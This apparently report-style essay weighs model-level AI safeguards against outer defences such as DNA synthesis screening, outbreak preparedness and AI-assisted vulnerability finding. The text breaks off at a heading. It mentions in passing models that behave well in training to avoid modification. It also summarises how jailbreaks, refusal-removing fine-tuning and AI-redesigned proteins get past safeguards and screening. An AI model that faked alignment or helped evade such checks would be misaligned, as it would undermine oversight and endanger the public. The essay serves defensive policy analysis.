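# Can layered defences and societal resilience make up for weak AI safeguards?

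## Why look beyond the model for protection

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop people from using them to do harm. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the models write back. These protections, whether in the model or in the service around it, are called model-level safeguards.

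Other protections exist elsewhere in society. A firm that makes DNA to order can screen orders before shipping them, and a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack no matter which AI system helped the attacker. Researchers use the term societal resilience for how well a society's systems can withstand shocks and harms, keep working through them, recover afterwards and adapt. This resilience matters more the less developers can rely on their own safeguards, which aren't currently fully reliable.

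### How well model-level safeguards hold

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, looked at what developers publish about prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had fallen slightly over time, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. If each try were independent, even a safeguard that stops about 93% of attempts would fail that often.

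Those models came out between April 2024 and July 2025, and newer ones are probably harder to trick. But newer models can also do more damage, and at least one leading developer doesn't think its filters have kept up. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it can improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for harmful use. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Delays cost Anthropic revenue, which makes the admission more credible than most company statements about safety.

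All of this concerns models that stay on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. The developer's filters don't come with the download, and users can undo refusal training with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

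*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score on a common performance index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap looks wider for hacking skills, where an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI put the leading open model six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, gives Epoch's average gap across all skills as about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

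These estimates are uncertain. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cautions against measuring every model in history with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Still, the estimates all fall between about three and seven months. During that time, most people can use a new capability only through a closed developer's filters. Afterwards, someone who wants roughly the same capability without the filters can probably download it.

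### Layers, and the holes they share

If no single safeguard is good enough, the obvious response is to use several, so that safety doesn't depend on every one of them working. This approach is called defence in depth. Nuclear engineers have long used it, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI now use the term to describe parts of their safety work. The usual illustration comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each protection to a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied this model to machine-learning safety in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Bengio and colleagues used it again in their 2025 update, with training methods as the first slice, followed by filters, monitoring after release, and societal resilience as the outermost slice.

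Layered defences are appealing because several layers can be much less likely to all fail at once than any one layer is to fail. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of the time, a shared cause defeats all three layers at once, while each layer's overall failure rate stays at 10%. When the shared cause is absent, each layer must fail about 5.3% of the time, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%. That is about fifty times the 0.1% chance if all failures were independent, but testing each layer separately would give the same 10% failure rate in both cases.

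A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the chance of joint failure at about 5%. Even a poor layer would help if it didn't share that weakness. If it failed half the time, independently of the others, it would cut the chance of joint failure to about 2.5%. Releasing a model's weights is a clear example of a shared cause of failure. It removes the input filter, the output filter and the developer's monitoring at once, and it exposes the refusal training to fine-tuning.

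Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far the inner layers are likely to fail together. They judged seven alignment techniques (methods meant to keep an AI system from causing harm) against seven conditions in which such a technique might fail. Three techniques that fit easily into the way companies train models today share nearly all their weaknesses: training a model on human ratings, training it on ratings from an AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable, for example, to models that behave well in training just to avoid being modified. All three could also fail as models become more capable. Human raters can't judge work far beyond their own skills, and the other two methods could fail if capability jumps suddenly from one generation of AI to the next. Six of the seven techniques could fail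 if models generalise in dangerous ways from their training to new situations. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses also require the most human effort or sacrifice the most performance.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it consists of theoretical judgements, with no measured failure rates. It mostly concerns AI systems that go wrong by themselves, so it applies only loosely to people who misuse them. Dung and Mai left monitoring and governance out of the comparison, but considered them promising additional defences because such measures differ so much from training techniques.

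Societal layers seem more independent of the model. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals, for example, has no effect on a company's two-step login. But some causes can weaken both the model's safeguards and the societal layers. A sudden jump in capability would outpace slow institutions as well as some training methods. An attacker skilled enough to beat the filters probably has a better than average chance of beating the next layer too, and defenders who rely on the attacker's own AI model may inherit its blind spots. Because of these shared causes, it still isn't safe to multiply the layers' failure rates together to get 0.1%.

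### Adaptation along the causal chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what the outer layers could consist of. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, that is, without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It compares this with climate policy, where countries build flood defences as well as cutting emissions.

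Bernardi and colleagues want more protection beyond the model partly because capable models are getting cheaper to train. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As the number of capable developers grows, governments would have to supervise ever smaller actors, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Restrictions on models also block legitimate uses. A model that won't discuss virology may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it hinders students and vaccine researchers too.

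The framework describes five steps leading from the development of an AI system to its eventual impact. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate it with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people, in this case the staff of an arms manufacturer.

| Step | In the spear-phishing case | What can intervene just before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write the emails | Train the model to refuse, or don't build the capability |
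| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users | Release it in stages; ban customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal automates the emails | *Avoidance*: make staff names and contact details hard to find; threaten credible punishment |
| Initial harm | The criminal gains access to sensitive files | *Defence*: train staff, flag suspicious emails, let few people open the files and only with a colleague's approval |
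| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | *Remedy*: keep false documents on the servers; give experts less reason to go and work for the buyer |

The measures in the first two rows change the model or who can get it, and those in the last three are adaptation. Remedies need preparation as much as defences do. In the example, the company has to plant its false documents before anyone breaks in.

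To find and maintain such measures, society has to keep running a three-step cycle: identify and assess the risks from AI systems, identify and assess possible responses, then implement the suitable ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to run this cycle "resilience", a slightly narrower definition than the usual one, which also includes the ability to withstand a shock.

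They acknowledge several ways the scheme could fail. Society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them. The worst case is harm that becomes permanent if left unchecked even briefly, because a cycle that learns from experience could not then correct it. AI's part in a harm can also be hard to notice because it is often indirect. They offer the individual measures as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one works. Open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, which makes the slow response to smoking a discouraging precedent.

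*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later essay by one of the same authors, restates the case with road safety as the main precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. The essay credits speed limits, awareness campaigns and changed norms about drink-driving, but also seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones, which are changes to the car itself. The precedent therefore supports working on the product and its surroundings together more than it supports relying on the surroundings alone. Road deaths also rose for much of a century before they began to fall, and a similar delay would be very harmful if the threat were a pandemic.

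### What anyone has tested, and who pays

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a full section on resilience. It sorts measures by four functions. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens, absorption keeps critical services running during it, recovery restores normal function afterwards, and adaptation transforms systems so that the next shock finds them less vulnerable. For a cyberattack these might be, in turn, stronger logins, the isolation of infected machines, restoration from offline backups, and a duty to report incidents so that others can learn from them. ("Adaptation" here names one function out of four. For Bernardi and colleagues it covers nearly the whole list.)

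The 2026 edition describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that resilience measures reduce vulnerability and speed up recovery, but little of the evidence comes from cases that involve AI. Untested measures may still be effective. Offline backups, for example, restore files whether or not an AI system helped to write the malware. But nobody knows how well measures designed for human attackers will work once attacks become much cheaper and more frequent.

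Measures also depend on one another in ways that testing each one alone would miss. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline employees from getting to work.

Little funding is explicitly for societal resilience. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each for projects that protect societal systems, up to £4 million in total. Microsoft and OpenAI put $2 million into a Societal Resilience Fund. Bengio and colleagues compare this with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone, and pledges of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The 2024 private investment was more than six thousand times the whole British programme.

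The comparison leaves out most of what governments already spend on public health and what companies spend on ordinary cybersecurity, much of which would also help against AI-enabled attacks. By far the largest pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion for a group of causes that includes technical solutions to AI resilience. If even a tenth of that went to resilience, the comparison would look entirely different. Even then, no single company would have much reason to pay for resilience, because its benefits spread across everyone and AI developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create. Similar incentives apply in climate policy, where adaptation receives 27% of total finance, according to an estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues.

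### Is safety a property of the model?

Some writers think defences against misuse should lie primarily outside models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether an output does harm depends on context that the model usually can't see. The same persuasive email to a company's staff could be marketing or phishing, because the danger often lies in a link or attachment that the criminal adds later. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for office work. Email providers and browsers can see the link, so they are better placed to stop the attack.

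*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite premise, that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that phishing is a favourable example for them, because each email is harmless without its context and good downstream filters already exist. Few people have an innocent use for detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, and the downstream defences are weaker and slower, so a refusal prevents harm that no browser will catch later. Three leading developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help people create biological weapons. A developer that runs its model as a service can also see some context, such as a long series of suspicious requests from one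 account.

The title claim also proves less than it may seem to, because safety depends on the model as well as the context. In the same hands, a more capable and compliant model will do more harm. The argument does imply that the right split between model-level safeguards and other defences varies with the threat, and that model-level safeguards are a poor fit for tasks where harmful and innocent requests look alike.

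### Open weights and marginal risk

The second argument for relying more on defences outside the model comes from the debate over open-weight models. It centres on marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A release adds little risk if a criminal could get the same help from a search engine, or if other defences would stop the attack anyway. The benefits of openness for research, competition and outside scrutiny may then easily outweigh the added risk.

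In a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

The restraint has lasted, even though President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight releases that July, and according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But the restraint was prudent because it came with a promise to monitor the risks and be ready to act, and NTIA's advice didn't bind later administrations to keep that promise.

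The most serious objection to the marginal-risk test is that small increases in risk add up. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 edition that each release may look acceptable next to the one before it while total risk climbs. If every release raised the risk by 5% over its predecessor, fifteen releases would double it, even though each one passed the test. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any open-weight model existed, would reveal the total increase, but it would also penalise the latest developer for what others had already released.

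NTIA's judgement also rested on the models of 2024. The open-weight models of December 2026 match closed models from the frontier about three months earlier, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are out. A finding of low marginal risk also depends partly on defences. A release that can be nearly harmless with good downstream protection may be reckless without it, so the case for openness is only as strong as the protections that actually exist against each threat.

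## Biological weapons: screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks

An AI model can give a would-be bioterrorist knowledge, but the attacker still needs genetic material, equipment and laboratory skill. The main protection outside the model is screening orders for custom DNA, with public health measures as a backup if an attack still happens. How much these defences must achieve depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's success at a task compared with working without it.

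### How much AI adds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial published up to then of uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's performance. The trial included 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus, using one that isn't known to cause disease. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

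That result rules out less than it seems to, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to finish the core tasks, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.35. Even the top of that range, applied to the internet group's 6.6%, gives a completion rate of only about 16%. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

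The trial is fairly weak evidence of how much later models help. Lack of hands-on skill held the novices back, and a model that answers questions better doesn't remove that obstacle. But the 2025 models made mistakes that newer ones probably make less often, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Uplift already looks much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

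Evidence on the newest models is thinner. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices drafted plans using either the company's new model or Kimi K3, a model already in circulation. Reflection concluded that neither offers novices material uplift. But the sample was small and contained a large outlier, so the trial is weak evidence that there is no effect, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

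Anthropic's own assessments are more worrying. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In its safety report *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, kept the same classification. These assessments are consistent with the trial, because a well-resourced group already has the trained staff and equipment that novices lack, so good advice may be most of what it is missing.

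### Checking orders for DNA

A scientist who needs a gene usually orders it online, and a synthesis company ships it within days. DNA synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before shipping. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Close matches get further review. The supplier also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

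An AI system can design a protein on a computer, but somebody still has to make the DNA, so synthesis is a choke point where suppliers can screen orders. Screening works the same way whether an attacker's instructions came from a filtered model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also has an advantage over a model's refusal, because a buyer whose order is flagged has already given the supplier a name and a delivery address, whereas someone who fails to trick a chatbot can often just try again.

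Companies began developing these checks voluntarily after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Most suppliers now belong to a consortium whose members commit to screening both orders and customers. But membership is voluntary, and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that the software raises many false alarms, which people have to review at some expense.

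Screening by resemblance can also miss a redesigned protein that keeps its function but looks unfamiliar to the software, and AI makes this weakness worse. In a Microsoft-led study published in Science, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI software to redesign harmful proteins and ran the results through the tools that suppliers use. They tested about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants. After the team patched the software, about 3% still got through.

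The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous. Many of the 72 proteins were toxins, which can't spread from person to person, so the result is only partly relevant to pandemics. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That is reassuring, but it also means that screening has hardly ever been tested against a real adversary.

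In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched tools on short fragments of redesigned proteins. Two reliably recognised fragments of just 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and upgrades improved the other two. The team still wants new approaches because protein design keeps improving. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles, starting with toxins as the easiest case.

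*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on several tasks, including evading DNA screening. A more capable model could therefore weaken both its own safeguards and the DNA supplier's check, and defences that can fail together provide less protection than they appear to.

### The American policy and who it leaves out

In 2024 the United States made screening a condition of federal research money, but relied mostly on suppliers to certify themselves. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, as part of Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. His AI Action Plan, released that July, relied mainly on defences outside the model to guard against biological weapons. It proposed that federally funded institutions buy only from suppliers that screen, with real enforcement, and that suppliers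 share information about suspicious customers. It also called for government experts to evaluate leading AI models for biological risks. It did not propose making developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and it encouraged open-weight releases.

The replacement rules arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, as a national policy known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats). Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must:

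- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through verified screening software;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards, verify the software and test it with mock attacks. This replaces what NTI calls "a patchwork of self-attestation". Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

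The biggest gap is that privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to bear the cost. A later administration could revise the policy because it is an executive measure, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

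Biosecurity researchers broadly welcomed the policy but had reservations, which Wang (2026) relays from reporting in Science in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but that a determined buyer could still get around it because of its wording and length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States, doesn't bind owners of older benchtop machines, and doesn't cover ways of obtaining a dangerous pathogen without ordering DNA. Better software may partly address Esvelt's objection, since two screening tools already work at 50 nucleotides, but it won't address Gronvall's.

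Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge the pending bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) reported in October that a bipartisan Senate bill to expand screening had not moved since January.

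The delay has come despite support from industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, as did leaders of DNA manufacturers. The AI companies had little to lose by signing, since most of the cost would fall on others, but the manufacturers were asking for rules that they themselves would have to follow.

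Outside the United States, the British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. But those rules would have little effect on a supplier with no American customers.

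### Why coverage matters more than accuracy

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a particular dangerous order, 72% of suppliers would stop it (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and a buyer who picked a supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time.

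A buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid screening by ordering from them. If better software raised recognition from 90% to 99%, 79% of suppliers would stop the order, but the informed buyer would still get through. If the last fifth of suppliers also screened, with recognition still at 90%, nine in ten suppliers would stop the order, and the buyer could no longer seek out a supplier that skips screening.

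This is why Monrad and colleagues also set a goal of "strategic ambiguity": a bad actor shouldn't easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. NSTM-6 conflicts with this goal because the government will publish a list of certified suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Researchers need that list to know where they may buy, so the conflict probably can't be resolved until screening is universal.

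Monrad and colleagues, who support screening, write that new laboratory methods already make screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself. They would give screening lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly forecasts that screening may keep most people from obtaining credible pandemic agents for many years, while advances in protein design gradually undermine it. Screening may therefore mainly provide time to build other defences.

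### Once an outbreak has begun

Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic came from nature or from people. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives these later defences similar weight, with one chapter on prevention followed by four on detection, attribution (establishing who was responsible), response and resilience. As the title implies, a country that can contain an outbreak gives attackers less reason to start one. This should deter governments more than a lone attacker who wants chaos, but containment saves lives in either case.

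Laboratories can detect an outbreak before hospitals do by testing sewage, because infected people shed many kinds of virus into it, sometimes before they feel ill. In San Diego, Karthikeyan and colleagues found new coronavirus variants in wastewater up to 14 days earlier than in patients' samples (*Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission*, 2022). If infections double every three days, responders who start 14 days sooner face about one twenty-fifth as many cases.

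Routine wastewater testing is mature and fairly cheap. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hired Verily for part of its national programme, at $38 million over five years. But most programmes test for a list of known pathogens and could miss an unfamiliar one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal it, but this costs much more because a new virus makes up a tiny share of what is in sewage. This kind of sequencing has mostly been tried in pilot projects.

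Protective equipment is the simplest of these measures. US-certified N95 respirators must filter out at least 95% of test particles, but the benefit to a population depends on who wears them. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports the best large trial, which tested cloth and surgical masks in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and promotion raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. Respirators worn consistently by essential workers should do considerably better, though no trial of that size has tested them.

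Respirators are already on the market, but supplies ran short in 2020, when the American stockpile held about 1% of what officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators cost roughly $20 to $50 each. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers at $40 apiece would cost $2 billion, plus storage and spare filters.

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light at a wavelength that damages airborne germs but hardly penetrates living skin or eyes, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus in an occupied room*, Buonanno and colleagues (2024) measured a 99.8% drop in infectious airborne virus in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages. Fewer germs in one room's air doesn't guarantee fewer infections across a city, because people also meet in places without lamps. Lamps typically sell for several hundred to a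 few thousand dollars each, but few buildings have them. Researchers are still studying the effects of long-term exposure and of the small amounts of ozone the lamps produce.

Vaccines have the best record. A volunteer received the first dose of Moderna's COVID vaccine 66 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. The American government alone spent at least $31.9 billion on developing, making and buying the mRNA vaccines. International health bodies now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but in August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

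Even 100 days would be too slow without the other measures. If nothing slowed its spread, a single infection that doubled every three days would grow to more than eight billion in that time. Real outbreaks slow down well before that, as people change their behaviour and become immune. If respirators and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to ten days, one infection would grow to only about a thousand in 100 days.

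### Whether attackers have the advantage in biology

Many people who study biological weapons think the offence-defence balance in biology favours attackers. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so one successful attack can reach millions of people, while defenders have to protect everyone. Attackers also choose when to attack and which pathogen to use, and may pick one that has no vaccine.

Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, is less pessimistic in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He argues that AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones from scratch, so preparing for pandemics of known viruses remains the most important defence. He also doubts that better chatbot safeguards would help much, because the tools that matter most for designing viruses are specialised biology models. If he is right, outer defences are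 needed even if language model developers perfect their safeguards. However, Anthropic has found five cases of people concealing their location while seeking Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous, and Panjabi reports that it banned the accounts. Monitoring by developers therefore catches at least some people whom a DNA supplier might never see.

The usual reply to the argument that attackers have the advantage is that broad defences work on any pathogen, natural or designed. This is largely true of respirators and far-UVC light if the pathogen spreads through the air, since an attacker can't design around a filter as easily as around a vaccine. It is less true of vaccines, which manufacturers have to make anew for each unfamiliar pathogen, and of wastewater tests that look for a fixed list of pathogens.

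Attackers probably have the advantage in the first weeks of an outbreak, and how long they keep it depends on what defenders bought beforehand. The cheapest broad defence, a stockpile of reusable respirators, would cost about a sixteenth of what the US government spent on mRNA vaccines for COVID. The stockpile would also help in the next natural pandemic, so the case for buying it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

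## Cyberattacks and synthetic media: defenders with the same tools

Societal resilience should work better against cyberattacks and faked media than against pandemics. Cyberattacks and fakes happen every day, so defenders get constant practice, and people can repair most of the harm by restoring files, refunding victims or correcting a false story. Defenders can also use the same AI systems as attackers. But these attackers don't have to order anything from a supplier, so there is no choke point like DNA synthesis.

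A successful defence lasts longer against cyberattacks than against synthetic media. A patch (a software update that fixes a flaw) removes the flaw from every computer that installs it, but a detector that recognises one fake video still has to judge the next one correctly.

### Why a finite stock of flaws matters

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, which attackers and defenders find separately and at random. Any flaw the defenders find becomes useless to the attackers. If each side finds 10 flaws, they will have about one in common, which leaves the attackers with nine. If each side finds 50, the attackers have 25 left. If each finds 90, the attackers are back down to nine.

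If attackers find A of the N flaws and defenders find D, the attackers can expect A × (N − D) / N zero-days. When both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, because the stock of flaws is finite and defenders eventually find nearly all of it. With 100 flaws, the attackers' best result is 25 zero-days if both sides find equal numbers, and 12.5 if defenders always find twice as many.

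The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaw, so defenders gain little by searching. In the model, this holds when both sides search only a little. AI could let defenders search beyond that point, and if both sides use similar tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which also favours defence. But the basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would win decisively only if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

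The model also treats a flaw as gone once the defenders have found it. The results change a lot if they fix only half of what they find:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Zero-days left if defenders fix everything they find | Usable flaws left if they fix half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, the defenders never benefit when both sides search more. So the case for optimism depends on how quickly people fix flaws as well as how quickly AI finds them.

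### Finding flaws has become cheap

The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and fixed 25%.

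These are pooled results, so any single system would probably do worse. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones programmers have overlooked for years. But the systems also found 18 real flaws during the final, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more in real software by March 2026.

The British government has tried something similar on its own code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month scanning public code with leading AI models. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in AI usage fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some of the flaws were already known. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

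Two such pilots have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government announced on 12 October that it would extend the programme. It is also considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

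The largest effort to give defenders a head start is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Within about a month, Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

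Anthropic has since widened access. In August it began letting business customers scan their code with its stronger Mythos 5 model, but they receive only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This seems a sensible compromise, because customers can fix their own software without getting a tool they could freely use on someone else's.

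### Fixing them is slower

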